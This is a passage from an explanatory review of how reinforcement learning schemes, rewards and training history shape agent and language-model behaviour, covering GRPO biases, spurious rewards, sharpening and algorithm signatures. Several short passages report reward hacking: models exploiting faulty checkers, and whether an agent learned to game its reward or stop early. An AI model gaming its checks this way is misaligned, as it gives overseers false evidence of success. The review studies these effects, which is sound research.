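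The errors also suggest how much training history matters. No model that adds up the values of separate features can get an error below 0.125 on the fitted data. The full model covers 89% of the distance from equal odds to that limit, while the version that uses only the last stage covers 67%. The most recent goal is therefore the best single predictor of an agent's behaviour, but including earlier training improves the predictions a good deal. Including the order of the stages improves them very little on average, even though order clearly matters for goals with a shared feature. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

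All 298 agents used PPO and the same network design, so the experiment cannot show whether training history matters more than the scheme. The fitted rates may partly be properties of PPO. Brown and Young call their framework independent of the network's architecture, but its latent updates are designed to follow a policy gradient, so a value-based agent might need a different simulation.

### Easily extracted features in GPT-2

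An older experiment found a similar preference for easy features in a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used PPO to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, to continue film reviews. The reward depended on a target feature of the prompt. In one task, each prompt began with a rating, and the model was rewarded for positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and for negative text otherwise. Prompts with high ratings also contained the word "review" next to the rating, so the model could earn the same reward by relying on that word instead.

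Before fine-tuning, Cruz and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each of the two features from the model's internal representations. They counted the bits needed to describe the classifier and its labels, where fewer bits meant an easier feature. When the two features always occurred together in training, models tended to rely on the easier one.

Counterexamples reduced the problem, but how many were needed depended on the features. In one task, the model stopped relying on the misleading feature once that feature appeared alone in only 1% of training prompts. The threshold was 5% in the task with ratings and 50% in a task where the target was especially hard to detect. In that last task, the model also started to do badly on prompts that contained both features, perhaps because it had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

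Pretraining had determined which features were easy before training with rewards began. Researchers had already found the same preference in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards, and this also supports the view that features matter more than the scheme. The evidence is limited because Cruz and colleagues studied one pair of features at a time and discarded runs that failed to learn the basic task.

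### Policy confounding

None of these experiments varied the update rule. Other work kept the task and network constant and changed only how the agents learned, and the agents came to rely on different features.

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek introduced the term policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (2024). An agent's policy determines which situations the agent sees, so the policy can create correlations that do not hold in the environment itself. For example, a robot takes the corridor to fetch coffee and goes to the printer room only to make copies. After enough repetitions, being in the printer room is a reliable sign that someone wants copies. If the corridor is then blocked and the robot has to reach the coffee machine through the printer room, it brings back copies instead of coffee.

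Suppose the agent's network keeps only part of the information about its state, such as its location. Under the formal definition, the policy confounds this representation if the average reward for an action at a location when the agent arrives by following its policy differs from the reward when someone places the agent there, whatever the rest of the state may be. The policy also confounds the representation if the probabilities of what happens next differ between these two cases.

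In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) illustrates this with a small task called Key2Door. The agent walks along a corridor of squares numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left end and a door at the right. It starts on square 2 and observes its location and whether it has the key. Reaching the door with the key gives a reward of 1, reaching it without the key gives nothing, and each step subtracts 0.01. A trained agent fetches the key and then walks to the door. It always has the key from square 3 onwards, so it can ignore whether it has the key there without losing any reward. But an agent that has learned to ignore this will still walk to the door if it starts next to it without the key, and will get nothing.

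### Training on returns or on advantages

Suau trained agents on this task with two versions each of PPO and REINFORCE. One version multiplies each update by the Q-value, the return that follows the action. This is still a policy-gradient method, not Q-learning. The other uses the advantage, which is the Q-value minus the average return the agent expects from its current state. Subtracting that average is a form of the baseline that Chung and colleagues studied, so the two versions have the same average update and differ only in individual samples.

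The difference matters when the network's representation merges several states into one. Suau shows that the advantage then equals

(1 − P) × ( Q − Q̃ )

where P is the share of that state and action among everything the agent does in the merged states, and Q̃ is the average Q-value of all the other combinations. The more often the agent repeats something, the smaller its advantage becomes.

In Key2Door, an agent that attends only to its location has the key 83% of the time when it reaches the square next to the door, even if it moves at random. Opening the door with the key has a Q-value of 1 and an advantage of 0.305, while trying the door without it has a Q-value of 0 and an advantage of −0.695. When the agent picks the best action 90% of the time, it almost always has the key, and the advantages become 0.006 and −0.994 while the Q-values stay the same. Training on the advantage therefore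 nearly stops reinforcing the routine success and strongly discourages the rare mistake. Training on the Q-value keeps reinforcing the success at full strength, but the mistake produces no direct update because its Q-value is 0.

Suau compared training on the advantage with training on the Q-value in Key2Door and two other gridworlds, with ten random seeds each. In the Frozen T-Maze, a green or purple signal at the start tells the agent which of two goals to visit. An agent that always takes a different path for each colour can forget the signal and rely on its position, but ice in the test version makes it slip from one path to the other. In Diversion, the agent never needs the lower row of the grid during training, but the test version forces it there. Agents trained on the advantage did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on the Q-value did poorly in the test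 versions.

To find out what the agents relied on, Suau compared their action probabilities with and without the key at each location, again using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A divergence near zero means the agent acts the same either way. He repeated the comparison after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps of training. The agents trained on the advantage depended more on the key. In the Frozen T-Maze, he changed only the colour of the signal in the agent's stored observations. By the end of training, the Q-value agent ignored the signal everywhere except at the start, while the advantage agent responded to it throughout the maze.

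The maze also gives a direct example of a behavioural bias. Several routes to each goal are equally short. The Q-value agent settled on the upper path for green and the lower path for purple, whereas the advantage agent kept using various routes. Both agents had the same task, and the reward favours neither habit, so the difference comes from the update. Nobody could have predicted this difference from Brown and Young's findings, because both agents also had the same training history.

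Most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch of experience to a standard size before updating the network, which can cancel the benefit of using advantages. Suau found that agents trained this way did not do well in the test version of Key2Door, because the rescaling removes the effect of P. He suspects this is why PPO struggled with such tests in *Bad Habits*, even though it uses advantages by default. Larger batches improved the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion because they are more likely to include the rare cases, but they had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze.

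Suau's three tasks were built to produce policy confounding, and he draws no conclusions about larger ones. His formula also assumes that the agent estimates Q-values at least partly from the returns it receives. If the estimates came from a network that missed the same information, they would contain the same error.

The experiments still show that training history and the learning scheme are hard to separate. The policy partly determines its own training history by choosing where the agent goes, and the update rule determines how strongly the agent learns from exceptions. This especially affects on-policy methods, which learn only from the current policy's episodes. Off-policy methods can still learn from episodes in which older policies took the agent down the corridor without the key.

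### How far an update spreads

What an agent learns early can shape its behaviour elsewhere only if an update in one state changes what it does in others. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) calls this interference. Interference also underlies policy churn, but some of it is necessary, because an agent can handle a new state sensibly only if training on other states has affected its behaviour there.

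Lyle and colleagues found that interference, the effect of an update in one state on a network's outputs in others, depends on the training scheme. Networks trained by temporal-difference learning, in which the agent adjusts each estimate towards the next one as Q-learning and Sarsa do, had weak interference and behaved rather like lookup tables. On tasks with frequent rewards, these networks generalised between states even less than networks with random parameters. In networks trained with policy gradients, an update in one state had a large effect on the policy in others.

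Their explanation begins with the kinds of error that temporal-difference learning corrects first. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every value estimate is 10 too high. The target for each estimate is then 9.9 too high, so the two differ by only 0.1 more than they should. Now suppose instead that states whose estimates are 10 too high always lead to states whose estimates are 10 too low, and vice versa. For an estimate that is 10 too high, the target is then 9.9 too low, a discrepancy of 19.9. Temporal-difference learning therefore removes errors that alternate between neighbouring states about 200 times as fast as errors that all states share.

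Lyle and colleagues prove this for tables of values and a fixed policy. They split the error into patterns, each with a number λ that describes how it changes from one state to the next. A pattern that is the same everywhere has a λ of 1, and one that reverses at every step has a λ of −1. After training for time t, each pattern has shrunk by the factor

exp( −t (1 − γλ) )

If the agent instead learns from complete returns, as REINFORCE does, all patterns shrink at the same rate.

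A neural network, by contrast, learns smooth functions most easily, but temporal-difference learning pushes it to fit abrupt differences between neighbouring states first. The network does this by learning features that keep those states apart, and it learns the broad structure that would help in new states later. Lyle and colleagues also trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then fine-tuned them on an ordinary value function. The networks fitted the training states but gave poor values for the states in between. The early targets had a lasting effect on the features, and in reinforcement learning the scheme supplies the early targets.

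One remedy is distillation, which trains a network to imitate the finished agent's policy and involves no temporal-difference learning. Lyle and colleagues report that it made agents better at handling new levels in ProcGen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels, and less sensitive to disturbances in their input.

The contrast is less sharp for PPO. In Brown and Young's agents, the policy and the value estimates shared the layers that process the image, so value learning helped form the features the policy used. The strong carry-over between goals in their mazes may still depend on the policy gradient. If Lyle and colleagues are right, an agent that learned by Q-learning would carry less over from a red ring to a red cross, and its preferences among unfamiliar objects would be less orderly. Brown and Young name deep Q-networks among the agents they would like to see tested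 next.

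## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new tendencies or amplifies old ones

The maze agents learned nearly everything they did from rewards. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits of wording, layout and reasoning that it learned from a huge body of text. If it behaves differently afterwards, the update rule may have introduced a new tendency, or training may have strengthened an old habit. Researchers have studied this mainly in mathematics, where a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. They call training with such automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

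### How GRPO works

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the question plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) begins by sampling a group of G answers to the same question. A checker gives each answer a reward R, normally 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives answer i the advantage

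Aᵢ = ( Rᵢ − mean(R) ) / std(R)

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate the average return, and GRPO does not need that network.

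Training then raises this objective:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective gives no further benefit for making a token in a right answer more than 20% more likely, or a token in a wrong answer more than 20% less likely, until the model samples new answers.

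### Why wrong answers get longer

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed to another possible cause, the division of each answer's loss by its length, |oᵢ|.

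Suppose two wrong answers in the same group have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −0.58. Dividing by answer length gives each token of the short answer a penalty of 0.0058 and each token of the long one 0.00058, a tenth as much. The model therefore learns to avoid short wrong answers more than long ones. Both answers earn a reward of 0, so this preference for longer wrong answers is a behavioural bias in the strict sense. Among right answers, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement.

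The overall effect on answer length depends on how often the model fails. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on right answers favours short answers, while training only on wrong ones favours long answers. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a simpler training method likewise produced longer answers when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones.

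Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the standard deviation. In code, the trainer divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. The result is an ordinary policy gradient with the group's average reward as the baseline. It matches the leave-one-out method in Geodesic's simulations except for a constant factor of G/(G − 1), which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

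They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on competition problems with each formula. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after it levelled off. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, while accuracy stayed about the same. The paper plots the lengths without giving values, so the size of the difference is hard to state. Still, this is close to a comparison at matched return in which only the algorithm changes, which is rare for language models.

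Other evidence also suggests that the bias affects how a model writes more than how well it scores. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* used the corrected formula to repeat its comparison of training on only right answers and training on only wrong ones, and the performance trends stayed the same.

Popular implementations of PPO have the same bias as GRPO. PPO's published formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues checked five popular open-source implementations and found that all of them do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. Predicting a model's tendencies from its training scheme therefore requires reading the code as well as the formula.

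It is less clear how much this bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers. Liu and colleagues compared them with answers from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The average right answer had grown from 621 characters to 4,965 and the average wrong one from 1,039 to 8,206, both about eightfold. Dividing by length should favour short right answers, so it can't directly explain why right answers grew. It could have lengthened them indirectly, since the same network writes both kinds of answer and a habit learned from wrong answers may spread to right ones. But a real benefit from longer reasoning would explain the growth at least as well.

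Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more relative weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or wrong. If one answer in eight is right, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 when half the group is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes this as giving very easy and very hard questions larger advantages than evenly split ones, which is true of the rare answer but not of the group as a whole. Ignoring signs, the eight advantages add up to 5.3 when one answer is right and 8 when four are. Without the division, the totals would be 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the influence of the question with one right answer from 44% to 66% of that of the evenly split question, and a single lucky success moves the model further than it would under the plain policy gradient.

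### Training on random rewards

A more drastic test is to make the reward random. If a coin toss determines whether each answer earns 1 or 0, every policy has the same expected reward. Noise will still change the model, but in different directions in different runs, so a change that recurs across runs must come from the training method and the model's existing tendencies.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this test with GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. They varied only the reward and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

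| What earned the reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The incorrect answers were the ones the model had given most often, so they were still likely outputs. Random rewards given with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70% produced similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, the model did not change, because every advantage was zero.

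Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often works through a problem by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% after training on spurious rewards. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%, so using code more often should raise accuracy. Accuracy also rose when the researchers increased the use of code by prompting for it or by rewarding it directly.

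The shift to code doesn't account for the whole gain. The two accuracies imply a starting score of about 49%. If both accuracies had stayed the same while the use of code rose to 90%, the score would have reached about 58%, and even with code in every answer it would have reached only 61%. That is a gain of at most 12 points, but Shao and colleagues measured 21. The model must also have become more accurate when it used code, when it didn't, or both.

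The same rewards improved other models much less. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. With spurious rewards, models from Meta's Llama family and the Allen Institute's OLMo family mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward was correct. The algorithm was the same throughout, so these differences are strong evidence that starting policies matter. Code reasoning was already common and useful in Qwen2.5-Math, so GRPO could amplify it.

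### Clipping, memory or prompts

None of this explains how random rewards can favour a habit. With random rewards, an answer's advantage is positive or negative by chance, so the plain policy gradient averages to zero. Shao and colleagues left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but attribute the effect to clipping in a February 2026 revision.

For example, if ε is 0.2 and two tokens start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the rarer token passes the upper limit when its probability rises above 0.12. Further positive advantages then have no effect, but negative ones still do, so random rewards push the token back down on average. The common token never gets this downward push, because its probability can't exceed 1, which is only 1.11 times its starting value. If either token's probability falls more than 20%, the reverse happens, and random rewards push it back up. Because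 only the rare token is also pushed down, training favours whatever the model was already likely to write over many updates.

The mechanism works only if the policy has changed since it generated the answers. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. If this explanation is right, random rewards should lose their effect when the trainer samples new answers before every update.

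A rival explanation is that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward signals, describes an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random rewards might therefore raise the MATH-500 score by making the model more likely to produce memorised answers.

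Shao and colleagues' own results partly support this. On the 2024 questions of AIME, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones added 15.3. On the 2025 questions, which postdate the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Code reasoning should help with new problems too, so its usefulness alone doesn't explain why the gains from the other rewards shrank. The 2025 questions may also be harder, but the correct reward still worked on them.

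*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the memory explanation by identifying layers in the network that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to recall during training. For these tests, it treats questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. This is open to doubt, because a model can also start getting a question right by formatting its answer properly or by using code.

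The prompt may matter as much as either mechanism. Liu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model without any reinforcement learning. It scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the standard Qwen template, the fixed text that surrounds a question, and 69.0% with no template. With the template used for R1-Zero, it scored zero. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official prompt, and training with random rewards raised the model's score to about 71%. Removing the template therefore gives most of that improvement without training. Shao and colleagues report that their findings on code reasoning hold across different prompts, although the model's starting score varies a lot with the prompt.

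Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several papers of this kind. They argue that reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the simpler alternative of putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' tests, four examples brought the Qwen model to 61.6%. The random-reward model scored higher, though the two teams' test conditions differ.

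Researchers also dispute the clipping explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the bias too small to carry a learning signal and observes gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. Comparing random rewards with and without clipping, on problems written after pretraining and with the best available prompt, would separate the explanations better than another test on MATH-500.

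The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test a new training method on several model families and include a run with spurious rewards as a control. This advice applies under all three explanations.

### Sharpening

Shao and colleagues cite Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for the broader hypothesis that reinforcement learning at the scale of open-source projects teaches no new reasoning abilities and only brings out ones that the pretrained model already has. Researchers often call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on answers it could already give.

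Sharpening can make a model better on a single attempt and worse over many. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose a model solves one question in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average pass@1 is 26%. With 32 attempts it almost certainly solves the first question and has a 48% chance of solving the second, so its average pass@32 is 74%. If training changes the two rates to 95% and 0.2%, pass@1 rises to 48% while pass@32 falls to 53%. An evaluator who looks only at pass@1 would miss that the model now almost never solves the second question.

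When GRPO samples eight answers to a question the model gets right 2% of the time, all eight are wrong 85% of the time, and the question then has no influence on the update. Training on easier questions still changes the shared parameters, which can alter the model's answers to hard questions, and training on the hard questions has few chances to counteract those changes.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reproduces the decline in a toy model, a small network that chooses among a fixed set of actions. After 200 steps of GRPO on easy tasks, pass@k had improved for every k from 1 to 32, but on the harder tasks pass@32 got worse during training. The paper attributes this to rank bias, GRPO's tendency to reinforce likely correct solutions more than equally correct but rare ones. This resembles the rich-get-richer effect in Geodesic's model. The proposed remedy gives extra reward to unlikely correct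 solutions. In the toy model, it made reinforcement much more even, spread the policy over more actions and greatly improved pass@32 on the hardest tasks, where ordinary GRPO had fallen almost to chance. Sharpening therefore depends partly on the training objective, which a designer can change, and not only on starting with a pretrained model.

Liu and colleagues' study of pretrained models supports the view that much of what reinforcement learning seems to create was there before. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already wrote remarks such as "wait" and "Aha" and rechecked its reasoning in a fair number of its answers to 500 problems. R1-Zero did so more often, and some researchers had described the habit as something that emerged during training. The habit was not obviously useful. When Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question that had prompted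 such checks, answers with checks were no more accurate than answers without them for nearly half of the questions.

They also trained three versions of Llama-3.2-3B with Dr. GRPO. The original model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 3.3% to 6.8%. A version with extra pretraining on mathematical text rose from 6.0% to 14.8%. A third version, which had also seen questions joined to their answers, rose from 0.1% to 20.7%, so the model with the lowest starting score ended with the highest. A starting score can badly understate what a model has learned, for example because the model doesn't yet respond to the test's template, so a low score before training is weak evidence that a later ability is new.

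Correct rewards improve performance more than random ones do, most clearly on fresh problems, so the reward's content matters too. But better performance on fresh problems doesn't show whether an ability is new, since the model may be using an old method more reliably. The strict version of the sharpening hypothesis would be false if a trained model regularly solved problems that its starting model could not solve in any practical number of attempts, even with its best prompt. This test is demanding because its result depends on how many attempts the experimenter allows.

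The same logic applies to unwanted behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can exploit a faulty checker only if it sometimes produces output that the checker wrongly accepts. Unlike Qwen models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B resisted this kind of reward hacking even after researchers had primed it.

### Staying close to the starting policy

In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) find that when a new task has several solutions, on-policy reinforcement learning favours those close to the starting policy. This preference would explain much of the above. They argue that it is also why a model forgets less of its earlier abilities under on-policy training than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate given examples.

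The earlier example of two successful actions, which start with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, gives a sense of the distances. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a new policy p from the starting policy p₀ is

D = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

Among all policies that always succeed, the one closest to the starting policy keeps the original 60:40 split, at a distance of 2.30. The exact policy gradient magnifies the split to about 92:8 because of the rich-get-richer effect, and ends at a distance of 2.57. Imitating a teacher who always takes the second action leads to a distance of 3.22. The policy gradient therefore stays closer to the starting policy than imitation does, but not as close as it could while always succeeding.

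The distances can differ far more in a language model. A teacher's examples may use a method that the model would choose once in a million attempts. Supervised training can teach it that method, at a distance of nearly 14. On-policy training would almost never sample the method, so it would have nothing to reinforce. This makes on-policy training conservative, so a designer who wants a new behaviour may need to supply it some other way first.

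Some trainers add an explicit penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This penalty is common when the reward comes from a learned model of human preferences, which is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out, as is typical when a program checks the answers. The preference that *RL's Razor* describes does not need such a penalty, because the model can learn only from answers it samples itself.

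Geodesic's variant with two ways of thinking showed that a small distance on the training task doesn't guarantee that a model behaves the same elsewhere.

### An agent before and after training

Mathematics problems reveal little about how a model acts over many steps. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), from the open project OpenThoughts-Agent, compares complete records of an agent's work before and after reinforcement learning. The agent is a language model with eight billion parameters that works by typing commands into a terminal. It first learned from a stronger model's solutions to software problems, and then trained by reinforcement learning on short Python puzzles.

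The researchers tested both versions three times on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks for fixes to real software.

| Average per attempt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of explicit thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 |
| Phrases of self-correction | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 |
| Tool errors | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Tool error rate | 31.6% | 35.8% |

The agent became more active in every respect and made more errors, and most of the extra errors came from the added activity. The published error rate matches errors divided by tool responses. Tool responses rose from 18.5 to 24.6 per attempt, and at the old error rate, 24.6 responses would have produced about 7.8 errors. The errors beyond that reflect a real decline in accuracy with tools.

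Raoof and colleagues argue that the agent had not learned to game its reward, because an agent exploiting a fragile checker would not be expected to make more errors. They also cite a rise in the share of commands that declare a task complete, from 1.9% to 3.0%, but this is weak evidence, because an agent that had learned to stop too early might show the same rise. The better evidence is that attempts got longer and results improved. The agent solved 18 tasks that it had failed before and failed only one that it had solved before.

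All the behaviours in the table were present before training, which fits amplification. The results from different starting points fit it too, because the rewards helped much more when the model had already learned from imitation. Without the earlier imitation stage, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's average score on three benchmarks from 2.7% to only 3.6%. With that stage, the score rose from 15.1% to 21.7%.

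The direction of the change depended on the training tasks. In a second run, Raoof and colleagues kept the starting model and the algorithm but trained the agent on freelance jobs, with another language model judging the work. The agent made 8% fewer tool calls, wrote 42% fewer thinking tokens and corrected itself 59% less. The researchers suggest that the Python puzzles rewarded persistence, because the reward stayed near 0.5 and was hard to raise, while the freelance jobs rewarded directness.

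Later in the puzzle run, the agent's persistence led it to think for so long that about 80% of its attempts ran out of time, and its reward fell from a peak of 0.51 to 0.14. The version in the table was saved before this collapse, and a later copy would have behaved quite differently.

The two runs are hard to compare because the same starting model corrected itself 0.63 times per attempt in the first comparison and 19.7 times in the second. The test tasks must therefore have been very different, and some of the apparent effect of the training data could come from the tests. The figures also do not isolate a behavioural bias, because the trained agent solved more tasks than the untrained one, and a better agent may need a different number of commands.

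The algorithm here was the leave-one-out method, with GRPO's division by the standard deviation added. The settings specify an average over all tokens instead of over each answer separately, so if the code follows them, division by length did not cause the longer attempts. Liu and colleagues found that changing the algorithm on the same data affected the length of wrong answers. Raoof and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and found that the agent's whole working style shifted in opposite directions depending on the data. The two effects can't be ranked because they are on different scales and in different tasks, but a prediction based on the algorithm alone would have missed most of the change in this agent's behaviour.

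## Whether schemes leave a recognisable signature at equal reward

Comparisons between schemes often mix differences in behaviour with differences in skill, as did the comparison of Raoof and colleagues' agent before and after training. If a scheme has a behavioural bias, its agents should show a signature, which is a pattern in behaviour that lets an observer tell them apart from equally good agents from other schemes.

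### What a fair test needs

To test whether two schemes leave different signatures, the agents must be trained in the same environment with the same network and reach the same return. Each scheme must also be used to train several agents with different random seeds, because two agents from one scheme will differ by chance. The differences between schemes must be larger than those between seeds to count as a signature.

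In Jensen's cliff grid with the higher start, all 55 shortest routes give a return of 39. Suppose five agents from each of two schemes have settled on such routes. The behaviour measure b is again the number of squares the agent enters directly above the cliff.

| | b of each agent | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 8, 7, 6, 5, 3 | 5.8 |
| Scheme B | 4, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1.8 |

A permutation test checks how likely chance is to produce this difference of 4. If the scheme had no effect, the labels A and B would be arbitrary, and all 252 ways of splitting the ten agents into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only four splits give a difference of at least 4 in either direction: the real one, the one that swaps the agents with a b of 3 and 4, and the same two with the labels A and B exchanged. The p-value is therefore 4/252, or 1.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

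Now suppose the values are 8, 7, 5, 2 and 1 for A and 6, 4, 3, 0 and 0 for B. The means still differ by 2 squares, but 84 of the 252 splits, a third, give a difference at least that large, so these results are not evidence of a signature.

The number of agents limits what the test can detect. With five agents per scheme, there are 252 ways to split them into two equal groups, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three per scheme, there are only 20 ways, so even two groups that don't overlap give a p-value of 10%.

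The sample size in this test is the number of agents, not the number of episodes or frames. Ten thousand frames from one agent all come from one training run, so a researcher who treats them as independent will find a "signature" that distinguishes almost any two agents.

Matching returns is harder outside a gridworld. A researcher can keep only agents whose returns fall in a narrow range, but these may be typical of one scheme and unusually lucky for the other. Stopping the better scheme early also equalises returns, but the comparison is then between partly trained agents and fully trained ones.

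### Recognising the algorithm from the screen

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents trained on 55 Atari games by seven algorithms, with at least three runs per algorithm. Two of the algorithms are policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), three are value-based (the deep Q-network or DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X) and two are evolutionary (an evolution strategy and a genetic algorithm).

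For each of 13 games, a separate classifier learned to tell from a single greyscale frame of play which algorithm had trained the agent. The dataset contained 2,501 frames from each agent, and 20% of the frames were used for testing. The classifiers' F1 score combines the share of attributions to an algorithm that are correct with the share of that algorithm's frames that are identified. A perfect score is 1, and guessing among seven equally common algorithms gives about 0.14. The average F1 ranged from 0.73 in Atlantis to 0.96 in five other games, and no algorithm scored below 0.5 in any game.

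These classification scores are high, but they don't show that the algorithms leave a signature at equal reward. The agents differed in skill, and most Atari games display the score on the screen. Better agents also reach situations that weaker ones never see. A classifier could therefore separate many of the algorithms by how well their agents play.

Another problem is that the test frames came from the same agents as the training frames. With three runs per algorithm, the classifier could succeed by learning to recognise 21 individual agents. Testing it on runs left out of training would rule this out.

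In Seaquest, a submarine game, the classifier mostly confused A2C, the evolution strategy and the genetic algorithm with one another. All three had settled on the same poor strategy, while Ape-X visited a different part of the game. A2C follows a gradient and the genetic algorithm makes random changes to whole networks, so very different update rules can lead to the same behaviour. Agents that share a strategy probably have similar scores, so this is the closest the experiment comes to comparing schemes at equal reward, and the signature is weak here.

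Such and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to what the agents saw. Agents trained with algorithms that represent the policy directly lost a smaller share of their score than value-based agents did. But the value-based agents started with higher scores, and an agent that hardly responds to the screen loses little when noise is added. The collection includes copies of agents saved when they reached human-level scores, and Such and colleagues planned to repeat the test with these.

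A second test added noise to the networks' weights. The A2C and IMPALA agents did somewhat better than the rest, though the trend was not clear. The researchers had expected the evolutionary agents to do best, because evolutionary training changes weights at random.

### Recognising the algorithm from actions

A record of actions is better evidence than a screen image because it doesn't display the score. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier to identify an agent's training algorithm from a sequence of 200 actions. The agents played Pong or Cart-Pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The algorithms were DQN, PPO, A2C and two others, ACER and ACKTR, that also learn both a policy and value estimates. For each algorithm and task, the researchers selected 50 agents that exceeded a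 minimum score and recorded 50 sequences from each.

In Cart-Pole, the classifier named the right algorithm 82.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It did better in Pong, where it identified every DQN sequence. A classifier that reads actions in order did much better than one that treats them as a plain list of features, such as a random forest, which reached only 44.6% in Cart-Pole.

Agents that reach the same minimum score can still have different returns, although in Cart-Pole their returns are close to equal. The usual reward is one point for every step before the pole falls, so agents that keep it up for all 200 actions have the same score over that period.

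Chen and colleagues then trained new Cart-Pole agents with different settings and gave them to the classifier, which had learned only from agents with default settings. The table shows the percentage it identified correctly.

| Algorithm | Default | Learning rate +50% | Learning rate −20% | Twice the training | One extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 95 | 80 | 72 | 88 | 96 |
| PPO | 99 | 98 | 91 | 83 | 65 |
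| A2C | 82 | 73 | 86 | 71 | 72 |
| ACKTR | 82 | 86 | 91 | 87 | 66 |
| ACER | 54 | 58 | 52 | 71 | 59 |
| Average | 82.4 | 79 | 78.4 | 80 | 71.6 |

The default result has the same weakness as the Atari classifier, because the sequences were split at random, so the same agents could appear in both training and test data. In the other columns, the classifier was tested on agents that were not in its training data and still did far better than chance, so it must have learned something that agents trained with the same algorithm share. This is the best evidence for a signature in any of these experiments.

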